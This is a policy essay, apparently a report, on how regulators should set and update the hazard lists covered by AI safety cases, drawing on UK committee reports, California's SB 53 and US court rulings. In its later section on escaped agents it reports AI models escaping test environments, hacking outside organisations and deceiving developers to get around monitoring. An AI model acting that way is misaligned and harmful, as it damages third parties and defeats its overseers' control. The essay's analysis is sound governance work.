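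He is right that a government that can block any model it likes could abuse that power to punish a company for its politics. But a court could guard against this without letting the developer choose a self-certified evaluator. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, notes that this evaluator might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. He also thinks Cimino was wrong to compare AI with workplace and chemical hazards, because some mistakes with AI could be permanent.

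By 19 October, three days after the leak, Anthropic had promised to revise the wording on state laws. In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he hadn't read the draft and that his staff had gone beyond their intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

It is hard to tell how far self-interest shaped the draft. Hashim thinks Anthropic put its business interests first, but also that it was trying to protect itself from an administration that had already targeted it. Mistakes and haste could explain some of the gaps too. Whatever the cause, the draft had weaknesses that outsiders spotted within days, even though Anthropic scored highest in Stelling and colleagues' study. The outsiders saw the text only because somebody leaked it.

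### A rival case written by outsiders

A regulator could have a second team argue that the system is dangerous. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators review such a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Unlike the risk case that Haddon-Cave proposed after the Nimrod fire, this would be a separate document, and outside experts could write it.

A risk case written by outsiders would help with missing hazards only if the outsiders had the right to raise new ones. In the method that Clymer and colleagues propose, the developer first describes the system and then specifies the unacceptable outcomes, such as the theft of the model or the creation of weapons of mass destruction. The rest of the safety case argues that those outcomes won't happen. If the developer leaves out manipulation, outsiders limited to the developer's outcomes could challenge every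 other claim without raising harms like that of the man who gave his savings to a chatbot.

The outsiders would also need access to the model and the company's records, or they would be guessing. The work would take a lot of time. The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's scheming case each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or nearly 80 working days in total, for one argument about one model. They found a problem with the case's scope, so outside scrutiny can catch this sort of omission. But few people have the necessary skills, and many of them work for developers or might want to.

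A team whose job is to argue that a model is dangerous also has reason to exaggerate. A regulator would need to act like a judge, hearing both sides with no stake in the result, and decide which of the risk case's new hazards deserve a full assessment. Otherwise the developer would have to respond to every frightening scenario its opponents could describe.

### Making developers explain what they left out

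Requiring developers to disclose the hazards they omit would be less demanding. For each type of hazard it considered and left out, a developer would have to publish its reasons, the evidence it examined, and what would change its mind. OpenAI, for instance, has five conditions for tracking a hazard, and it would have to explain which of them persuasion failed to meet. The public could then see whether the company had tested for the danger and found little, or had decided it was too hard to measure.

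A company could avoid the rule by claiming that it had never considered a hazard. To prevent this, the regulator could require each company to explain why it left out any hazard that appears in another leading developer's framework. Because Google DeepMind tracks manipulation, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI would each have to explain why they don't. The differences between companies' lists would then be useful even when a company chose not to copy its rivals.

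The same rule should cover changes. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of revisions and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a weaker commitment. Anthropic, for example, would need to explain why it went from covering the usual four kinds of weapons to only chemical and biological ones, which would take only a sentence or two.

Reasons aren't worth much if nobody can check them, though. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained at length why it had left out aircraft, but it relied on secret studies. If details of a dangerous capability have to stay secret, the developer could give them to an independent reviewer.

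Disclosure works badly for hazards that only the developer has noticed. A written record of engineers' worries about a danger would be very useful to anyone who later sued the company, so managers might discourage staff from making one. Penalties for hiding hazards that staff had reported would help, as would legal protection for those staff.

### A public record of safety choices

A regulator or research institute could also maintain a public taxonomy of developers' safety choices, sorting each company's decisions under common headings, such as how it looks for unknown hazards and who can remove a hazard from its list. Anybody could then compare companies without reading a dozen differently organised policies.

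Stelling and colleagues have built something close to this by publishing their quotations and reasons along with the scores. They argue that such comparisons show what is feasible. If one company publishes detailed thresholds, its competitors can't easily claim that doing so is impractical. They also cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators.

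A taxonomy would need regular updates, and it would still describe only what companies disclose. Someone would also have to choose its headings, and if they left out manipulation, a company that ignored it would look no worse than one that had studied it for years. The people maintaining the taxonomy should therefore accept suggestions for new headings from outsiders, and developers shouldn't be able to veto them.

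## Whether the list should stop at catastrophes

Two British parliamentary committees reported on AI between September and November 2026 and focused on different harms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concentrated on discrimination, loss of privacy and the difficulty of getting redress. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote mostly about misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control, and cited the head of MI5 on rogue actors' interest in biological weapons.

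The two committees' jobs explain much of the difference. Parliament appoints one to consider human rights and the other to scrutinise the business department. They overlap a little, since the business committee gave a chapter to digital rights and the human rights committee wants to ban AI that could escape human control. Still, a hazard list written by either would probably be much more detailed on its own subject, so the choice of who writes the list largely determines how broad it is.

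Ministers can also change what an existing body looks at. When the British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that some risks "already manifest as harms to people today". In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter that the new name reflected its focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He added in a statement to Parliament that its work didn't centre on free speech or "deciding what counts as bias" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He maintained that the risks named in his letter had always been its priorities.

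Kyle's list is narrower than AI safety in general, but it isn't limited to catastrophes, because it includes fraud, and most frauds have one victim. People who argue for a "narrow" list may mean quite different lists, covering only mass deaths, only crimes and attacks, or only harms that other laws miss.

### What governments and companies listed in 2024

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), by Yi Zeng, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, compares the risks that governments and companies were worried about in mid-2024. The researchers went line by line through eight government policies and 16 policies from nine AI companies, and extracted every risk they found. They grouped the resulting 314 risks into 45 categories.

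| Policies | Categories covered, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and data protection law | 23 |
| EU: parts of the AI Act with mandatory requirements | 7 |
| US: executive order of October 2023 | 20 |
| China: five regulations | 23 |
| DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI: usage policies | More than 70% each |

The exact numbers depend on how one sorts the wording. In the companion paper *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) counted 11 categories, rather than seven, that the AI Act treats as high-risk or unacceptable.

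In 2024, the three governments agreed mainly on everyday harms. Both papers report seven shared categories, although they list them slightly differently. Both lists include automated decisions about people, unsafe autonomous systems, advice in regulated fields such as medicine, misrepresentation, privacy violations and discrimination, and neither includes weapons.

The differences between the lists often reflect who wrote them. Only China included disrupting social order. The American executive order, from a Democratic president, included harm to workers, which none of the nine companies mentioned in their policies.

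The companies' usage policies covered far more than the governments did, but these policies forbid customers to do certain things, and the researchers deliberately left out safety frameworks. A company can forbid harassment in one sentence, whereas showing in a safety case that its model won't help with harassment would take months of testing. The researchers suggest that governments could add requirements without burdening some companies any further. That seems right for rules about what customers may do, but not for safety cases.

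Since 2024, American and European lists have moved towards catastrophes, at least for frontier models. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, and his own order of June 2026 covers only hacking abilities. The new state laws name only catastrophes. The EU's AI Act has banned practices such as social scoring since February 2025, but after the dispute over discrimination, the code for the most capable models has only four compulsory hazards. China has added compulsory labels for AI-generated content.

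### Reasons to keep the list short

Few people can review a frontier safety case. Google DeepMind's outside reviewers spent nearly 80 working days on one argument about one model. At that rate, four hazard types would take about 320 days per model, and the EU's 23 categories would take more than 1,800, or about eight years of one person's work. Most categories wouldn't need that much time, but reviewing them would still occupy some of the same experts, and a regulator with 23 sections to read may read the one on biological weapons less carefully.

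Supporters of a short list want to reserve the government's experts for the worst dangers. In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* proposed that governments should test for "the most consequential risks", alongside testing by the companies and independent assessment by qualified third parties. Microsoft has an interest in how many tests there are because it would be subject to them, but reviewers are scarce. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also favours a narrow bill on frontier AI safety, which would leave others to fill in the technical details.

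Catastrophes can also be easier to define. A reviewer may struggle to estimate the chance that a model will help start an epidemic, but everyone agrees that an epidemic would be bad. It is harder to say what counts as failure for many everyday harms. Zeng, Yang and colleagues wrote 5,694 risky requests covering all 314 risks in their taxonomy and measured how often each of 22 models refused them. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89% of the time, and Databricks' DBRX Instruct 15%.

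All the models tested are now old, but the results illustrate a lasting problem. The models were especially unlikely to refuse requests for advice in regulated fields such as law and medicine. The benchmark counts answering as a failure, yet somebody who can't afford a lawyer may be better off with an imperfect answer than with none. The researchers accept that refusing everything may not be ideal. A regulator would have to decide what counts as good behaviour before it could judge anyone's test results.

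On the other hand, a harm may lack good tests because nobody has put it on a list. The researchers checked three earlier benchmarks and found that all three left out automated decisions about people, even though the EU, the US and China all had policies on them. If a regulator lists only hazards with established tests, researchers will have less reason to develop tests for the others.

The British government's main argument for a short list is that other laws already deal with everyday harms. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Joint Committee that data protection, equality and human rights law apply to AI just as they do to older statistical methods, according to a UK Parliament transcript. In a written answer of April 2026, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces, he argued that regulators should deal with nearly all AI at the point of use. This makes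 sense when the harm depends mainly on how somebody uses a system. An employer that uses AI to reject job applicants knows what the job requires and which applicants it rejected, and employment tribunals have decades of experience with discrimination.

Some supporters of a short list also fear censorship. China's rules cover content that subverts state power, damages state interests or undermines national unity, and *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* describes Chinese regulators' efforts to enforce these categories as censorship. A democratic government could abuse a heading such as "disinformation" more subtly. Suppose a company is waiting for permission to release a model that cost it billions, and an official mentions that the model seems critical of the government's immigration policy. The company would have a strong reason to change the model even if the official didn't order it to.

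This is a good reason to keep a model's political opinions out of a safety case, but a short list wouldn't guarantee that. China's *Basic Security Requirements* lists 31 kinds of risk, including some of the political ones, so limiting a list to "security" won't keep those opinions out if officials can decide what security means. Many everyday harms also have nothing to do with opinions. For example, a reviewer can check whether a model leaks medical records without examining its answers about immigration.

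### Reasons to go further

Regulators can learn about everyday harms without forecasts. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, scans faces in public places without consent, and produces fake sexual images of women and girls. Barrett (2023), in *Safeguarding AI*, argued that the best way to prepare for possible existential risks is to start regulating present harms. A regulator would get more practice that way, because it could compare its decisions with what happened afterwards, but the experience might not help it much with biological weapons.

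Small harms can also add up to more deaths on average than a catastrophic risk. The threshold in Buhl, Sett and colleagues' sketch is a one-in-ten-million chance per year of 1,000 deaths, which averages 0.0001 deaths a year. If a chatbot with 100 million users contributed to one user's suicide each year, that would be 10,000 times as many deaths, but a list that stopped at catastrophes would leave this harm out.

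The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a catastrophe could kill millions, society might never recover from the worst ones, and nobody can estimate a one-in-ten-million chance with much confidence. These are reasons to take catastrophes very seriously, but they don't explain why 1,000 deaths should count when they happen together and not when they happen one at a time. The American state laws have the same gap, because their definitions require the deaths or losses to come from a single incident.

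AI makes this kind of accumulation more likely. According to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*, the committee heard that British policy would fail to deal with AI's "highly scalable harms". A prejudiced manager can reject only the people who apply to one firm, but if thousands of firms screen applicants with the same model, it may reject the same people at all of them.

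The Joint Committee on Human Rights also disputes the government's claim that existing law is enough. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) explains that British laws apply mainly when somebody puts an AI system to use. No regulator can test a system before release or block a dangerous one. Developers can use contracts to pass liability to their customers, who often have less money and know less about the model. The employer who rejected the job applicants may be breaking the law because of a bias that only the developer can fix. The Center for Democracy and Technology found a similar gap in European law.

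The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). Ministers hadn't used this power by October.

### The Joint Committee's proposals

The committee wants a much broader law. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 formal recommendations. Under the proposed AI Bill:

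- Systems would fall into levels of risk, with light rules for uses such as shopping and planning social events.
- Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them.
- Developers and everyone else in the supply chain would have to look for risks and prevent unacceptable ones, with duties that matched their role.
- Some practices would be illegal, including subliminal techniques and AI that infers people's emotions. A public consultation would settle the details.
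- A single independent regulator would write codes of practice, handle concerns from the public and punish companies that broke the rules.

The ban would also cover artificial superintelligence and other very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. A human rights committee has produced one of the widest lists anywhere, from biased profiling to the loss of human control, which shows that a body concerned with everyday harms can also address catastrophes. In its proposals, the committee doesn't explain how a regulator would find enough staff to examine all these hazards.

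A safety case would be an obvious way to apply for approval under the committee's scheme, although the scheme wasn't designed around safety cases. The committee's report gave the government two months to reply. Privacy International complains in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

### What safety engineers would include

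Some of the best-known British researchers on safety cases also want them to cover more than catastrophes. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) observe that work on frontier AI has dealt "almost exclusively" with large-scale risks from dangerous capabilities. They consider this work essential but want to connect it to the harm AI can do in ordinary products and services.

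BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". One of the paper's examples is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. It might recommend a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. An integrated safety case would connect that danger to how engineers trained the model, for instance by penalising it for such recommendations. A balanced case would weigh safety against values such as privacy and fairness. If the system became safer on average by becoming worse for one group of patients, whoever wrote the case would have to say so and justify it. A grounded case would rely on established safety practice, such as starting from hazards and matching the effort to the risk.

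The complete argument has four parts:

1. An ethical argument sets out the trade-offs between safety and other values, and why the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, should accept them.
2. A system argument covers everything around the model, including the doctors who are supposed to check its advice.
3. Another argument covers any model that engineers trained for a specific purpose, including whether its training data were suitable.
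4. The last covers any general-purpose model, its dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

Today's frontier safety cases mostly deal with the fourth part. The developer of a general-purpose model might not have to write the other three, because the company that sells the sepsis system knows far more about intensive care. A safety case can therefore be wide even if the model developer's list is fairly short, as long as someone else is required to write the rest. But when the developer sells its own chatbot, there is no other company to write the other parts.

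The BIG argument explains how to present a trade-off between safety and fairness, but not who should make it. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge critics who point to a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as regulation. That is a reason to be cautious about extending them to harms that are even harder to measure.

The 2026 criticism of frontier safety cases by Feakins and colleagues isn't independent support for a wider list, because it comes from the same university and Ibrahim Habli is an author of both papers. They also notice the focus on catastrophes, but they object much more to how AI researchers build their arguments. For example, they complain that one published sketch backs a claim about cyberattacks with test evidence alone, without arguing why it supports the claim. They also dislike the idea of a separate safety case for each stage of training, because decisions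 at one stage affect the others.

Someone who wants a short list could accept nearly all of this. The paper's worked example covers weapons of mass destruction and deceptive alignment, both already on catastrophe lists. The paper defines a safety-critical system as one whose failure could cause death, serious damage to property or damage to the environment. A system whose failure could cause a single death meets that definition, which makes it much broader than the American state laws. Discrimination and loss of privacy don't clearly fit, so traditional safety engineering supports covering more physical harm but doesn't settle whether a safety case should protect people's rights.

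### A chatbot and a user's illness

Mental illness is a good test of the two designs because the harm is serious but usually affects one person at a time. In a hypothetical case, a start-up builds a companion app on a large developer's model. One user has bipolar disorder and has been sleeping three hours a night. She tells the app that she is going to sell her flat and start an airline, and it calls the plan brilliant. When she complains that her medication makes her feel dull, it agrees that she seems better without it, and two weeks later she is in hospital.

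**With a short list**, the developer's safety case covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Reviewers correctly approve it without anyone having to ask how the model affects people who are unwell. The start-up needs no approval. A medicines regulator would probably take an interest only if the app claimed to treat an illness, and a data protection regulator could ask how the app stores her health information but not whether its advice was sensible. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, but she never mentions suicide.

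After she falls ill, she could sue, but she would have to show that the app made her worse when her illness might have worsened anyway. If the developer's contract passes liability to the start-up, she may end up suing a small company that can't retrain the model, and other apps would go on using it.

**With a wide list** like the one the Joint Committee proposed, both companies would have to look for the danger. The developer could have psychiatrists play patients in conversations over several weeks and check whether the model encourages delusions or advises people to stop their medication. The start-up would study the risks of its own product, such as a feature that sends affectionate messages at 3 a.m. If the app counted as high-risk, the regulator could refuse to approve it.

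| | Short list | Wide list |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the danger | Doctors, courts and existing regulators | The developer and the start-up, checked by an AI regulator |
| When | After users become ill | Before release, and again when people complain |
| With what powers | Mainly compensation, probably from the start-up | Refusal of approval, and penalties for either company |

The wide design is clearly better for this user, if it works. The committee focused on equality, privacy and redress, so somebody would first have to decide that a companion app poses a high risk to human rights. But an official might easily group a friendly chat app with shopping assistants.

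Evidence would also be hard to produce, because existing tests wouldn't be enough. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* found that government policies were often too general to cover a model that promotes self-harm, although China required an ethics review for some systems that strongly affect people's emotions. Zeng and colleagues tested for self-injury and found that models were less likely to refuse requests about cutting than about suicide or eating disorders. But they used single requests with an obviously risky purpose. The woman with bipolar disorder never asks for anything dangerous, and each of the app's replies might look harmless by itself.

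A regulator also can't just count how many users become ill. People who are already unwell may spend more time talking to chatbots, so researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use one. Some lonely users may also get better, and delaying the app would harm them. A reviewer couldn't weigh these effects properly until many people had used the app.

A regulator could therefore put mental illness on the list without making release depend on it. The developer would have to run the long conversations, publish the results, and give independent researchers data on what happened to users. The government's own reviewers could reserve their time for weapons and loss of control. But somebody would need the power to restrict the model if the data showed harm, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of such a power among the ten gaps in Britain's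 framework.

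## Whether the list can keep up with new hazards

Somebody will eventually have to add to any hazard list, however wide it is at the start. Legislators have the stronger mandate to add hazards because voters can remove them from office, but each addition needs a majority and must compete with hundreds of other bills. Agency staff are unelected but can work on the list all year.

METR's estimates give some idea of how far models could advance during a delay in updating the list. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a year contains about 3.3 doublings, which multiply the horizon by about ten. Over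 two years the horizon would grow about a hundredfold, for example from one hour to a hundred hours.

How long a model can work is a measure of its capability. A model that can work for ten times as long isn't ten times as dangerous, and it doesn't create ten times as many types of hazard. OpenAI's 2023 framework already covered cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy, which are still most of the categories people argue about, so a list may rarely need additions. But a hazard that is theoretical when a legislator introduces a bill could be practical by the time the bill passes.

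The growth rate seems fairly reliable. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or sevenfold growth a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. If the same margin applies to the November figure, horizons grow by a factor of between eight and 13 a year. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

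Legislatures can move faster than people expect. California's SB 53 took less than nine months from proposal to enactment, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws. But at METR's current rate, time horizons would grow about fivefold in that time. California had also lost a year because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, he argued that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

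### Four ways to write the list

A legislature can write a closed list into a statute, let an agency amend the list, impose an open duty, or combine named hazards with an open duty.

| Design | Who decides that a new hazard counts | How long it takes | What a developer can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list in a statute | The legislature | Usually months or years, with no guarantee of a decision | Nearly everything |
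| List that an agency can amend | The agency, within limits set by the legislature | Weeks in an emergency, otherwise often more than a year | The current list, and roughly what might join it |
| Open duty | The developer, then whoever reviews the safety case | No legal delay, but somebody has to notice the hazard | Little, until reviewers have decided some cases |
| Named list with an open duty added | The legislature or agency for named hazards; the developer and reviewers for others | No legal delay for the duty; a new name takes as long as in the first two rows | The named hazards, but not everything else |

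Predictability matters because a developer needs months to prepare some kinds of evidence. If reviewers can raise a new hazard the week before release, the developer may have to delay a model for reasons it couldn't have foreseen. But if the list is completely predictable, the developer also knows which hazards it can ignore.

An agency may be no faster than a legislature. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about 19 months, from August 2005 to March 2007, to revise its list of threats after Congress told it to. An agency's main advantage is that it can start without assembling a new legislative majority. A legislature can also give it emergency powers.

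Some wording also goes out of date faster than other wording. SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that such thresholds quickly become poor guides to what a model can do. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. They also doubt that a regulator could solve the problem by updating the figure, partly because the government lacks technical expertise. They would instead regulate companies based on criteria such as spending on AI research.

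Their criticism applies less to hazard lists. "Biological weapons" will mean much the same thing whatever methods developers use to train their models. A list of harms should therefore last longer than a list of technical properties, although the conditions attached to a harm can still become outdated. For instance, SB 53 covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and people may disagree about what counts as oversight when one person supervises a thousand agents.

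### Agents that escaped their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. The following week, Anthropic reported that its models had done much the same to three organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026).

The list in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already included part of this hazard, because it names loss of control. But an escape counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could cause more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

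Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control qualifies only if it causes death, injury, or the much larger harm that the law calls catastrophic. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can qualify without hurting anybody, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

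Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the first rogue AI hacks a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but a month after the hack it wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

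Suppose the state required safety cases, and someone wanted every case to cover agents that escape from test environments, even if such agents haven't yet caused a disaster.

**With a closed list in a statute**, legislators would have to amend the law to add a hazard. Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans in September (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)), and the agencies published recommendations on 18 November. If a bill follows in January 2027 and moves as fast as SB 53, Newsom's successor could sign it in September, and it would take effect in January 2028. That is about 17 months after the first disclosure, and at METR's rate, time horizons would grow nearly thirtyfold in that time. California can bring a law into force immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Until the amendment took effect, developers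 could leave escapes out of their safety cases, knowing that no reviewer could object.

**An agency with the power to amend the list** could have begun work the day after OpenAI's disclosure. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's pace, it would still have finished in early 2028, slightly later than the legislature. With an emergency power, it might have added escapes by September 2026. Developers would have had a few weeks' warning and would have known from the agency's draft what evidence to prepare.

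**Under an open duty**, like the one British offshore operators have, developers might have had to address escapes before any happened. OpenAI had put bypassing safety mechanisms on its research list in April 2025, so it would have struggled to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. But if the duty covered only hazards that "could kill many people", the company could have argued that breaking into a website doesn't qualify. Reviewers would then have had to decide whether a model that can escape a test could later do something much worse.

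If no reviewer checks in advance, a court may decide which hazards a developer should have covered. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, claiming that its lack of safeguards led to the hack that damaged Hugging Face (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). Other developers could learn from a judgment what precautions to take, but it would come long after the damage.

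**With named hazards and an open duty**, roughly the EU code's approach, the developer would have to examine escapes as soon as it had reason to expect them. An agency or legislature could then add escapes by name, so that a developer could no longer argue that escapes fell outside the general test. This design requires developers to examine new hazards earliest and later removes most of the uncertainty about whether those hazards are covered, but it depends on reviewers who will reject a poor search for hazards.

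Broad European rules don't guarantee that regulators will hear about such events either. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act required developers to report the Hugging Face hack but may not require them to report future incidents.

### How much Congress can leave to an agency

If Congress wanted a federal agency to add hazards, it would have to write that power carefully. Three recent Supreme Court decisions explain why.

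*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned a plan to cut carbon emissions by moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Environmental Protection Agency based the plan on a general power to set emission limits. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to point to clear permission from Congress when it claims power over a question of vast economic and political importance. An agency that used a vague phrase such as "other serious risks" to make developers answer for job losses would risk losing for the same reason.

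In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year practice in which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. If a statute listed "loss of control" without defining it, an agency couldn't count on a judge to agree that the term included an escape from a test. But the court also recognised that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, in which case judges check whether the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion.

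In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court considered whether Congress had given away too much of its power to make law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund, paid for by telecoms companies, that subsidises phone and internet services. The challengers argued that Congress had let the commission decide how much to collect with almost no limits. The court upheld the scheme by six votes to three because Congress had set a general policy and boundaries.

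The law behind that fund is a useful model for a hazard list. Congress expected technology to change, so it told the commission to revise the list of subsidised services periodically and gave it factors to consider, such as whether a service is essential to education or public safety. The court also allowed a private company to calculate the payments, since the commission kept the final decision. An AI agency could probably take technical advice from developers or a standards body if it also kept the final decision.

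A clause along these lines would have a good chance of surviving all three kinds of challenge:

> The agency may by rule add a type of hazard to the list if it finds that frontier models could foreseeably cause death, serious injury or major property damage in that way, that no listed type already covers it, and that developers can produce useful evidence about it. The agency must publish its reasons. It may not remove a type listed in this Act, or add one because of the opinions a model expresses. Developers must assess an added type, but adding it does not by itself prohibit any model.

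The clause gives the agency explicit power to add hazards, so it wouldn't need to stretch an existing heading. It also shows that Congress meant the list to grow, which should help if a court treats an addition as a major question. The findings and prohibitions give judges limits to enforce. Model escapes could qualify even though none has killed anybody, because the test is what models could foreseeably do.

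Senator Cantwell's outline introduces its hazards with "including", which by itself would be weaker protection. Judges often read a general phrase as covering only things similar to the examples that follow it. Escapes would be covered because she named them, but an agency that wanted to add manipulation to a list of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control might lose in court.

The clause deliberately leaves out discrimination and loss of privacy. Congress could cover them by adding harm to legal rights to the test, but it would need to state that choice more clearly the broader it made the test. A state legislature has more freedom because these federal rulings don't limit what it can delegate to its own agencies, though state constitutions set separate rules.

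### Regulations made by British ministers

Britain has fewer legal obstacles. Parliament can pass an Act that lets a minister change a list by regulations. Courts can strike down regulations that go beyond the Act, but they can't strike down the Act for giving the minister too much power.

Parliament chooses how closely to supervise the minister. Under the negative procedure, regulations stand unless either House votes against them, normally within 40 days. The affirmative procedure requires both Houses to approve them. An Act can also let the minister make urgent regulations that take effect at once but lapse unless both Houses approve them within a fixed period.

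A British minister could therefore add escaping agents to a list within days, but Parliament would have little control over the decision. Members usually can't amend regulations, only accept or reject them, and the Commons rarely rejects them. The standard example dates from 1979. Parliament would probably not stop a minister who added a hazard to punish an unpopular company, or left one out to please a rich company. An Act could reduce that danger by requiring the minister to take published advice from AISI first and explain any decision not to follow it.

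Being able to change the law quickly doesn't help if ministers can't decide what to change. By October 2026 they still hadn't used their power under the Crime and Policing Act. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that month that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants more flexible regulation, but ministers also need a reason to act by a particular date.

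### Keeping the list up to date

SB 53 requires an annual review of which companies the law covers, but not of which hazards it covers. The law firm Goodwin explains in *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) that the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department doesn't have to consider whether the definition of "catastrophic risk" leaves out any hazards.

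The annual review produces only recommendations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update these definitions by regulation, but the final law leaves the decision to the legislature. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have delegated this, with an agency updating the definition of a "covered model" every year, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. Adding "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" to the annual review would be a small amendment, and it would at least put the question of missing hazards before legislators every year.

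SB 53 also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company that stopped tracking a hazard would have to explain why if the change was material. But the law defines a framework as a plan for catastrophic risks, so developers don't have to look beyond the hazards the state has already named.

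In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the difficulty as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait leave people exposed. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later rules, in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the results, and public bodies check them. They warn that early choices, such as how officials sort through incident reports, will shape California's approach for years. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and one has joined the state office that receives the incident reports.

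The approach makes sense for hazards that give some warning, provided the warnings reach the state. SB 53 mostly requires reports only after injuries, so the state could miss many informative incidents. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also recommends wider reporting, citing dozens of recent escapes. Its other proposals include powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors, a hazard SB 53 doesn't name.

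Wider reporting could also force a decision. Under an *incident trigger*, a defined event would give the agency a deadline to respond. For example, if a model got into a computer system that its developer had no permission to use, the agency would have 60 days to propose a new hazard type or publish its reasons for not doing so. After OpenAI's disclosure, that deadline would have fallen in September 2026. Someone outside the company who noticed the problem could trigger the same deadline by filing a petition. California's emergency office must currently review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

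The agency would need to group similar incidents because there would be too many to handle individually. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. An incident trigger would not work for a hazard whose first incident is an epidemic, so the agency would also need the power to act on experiments and forecasts.

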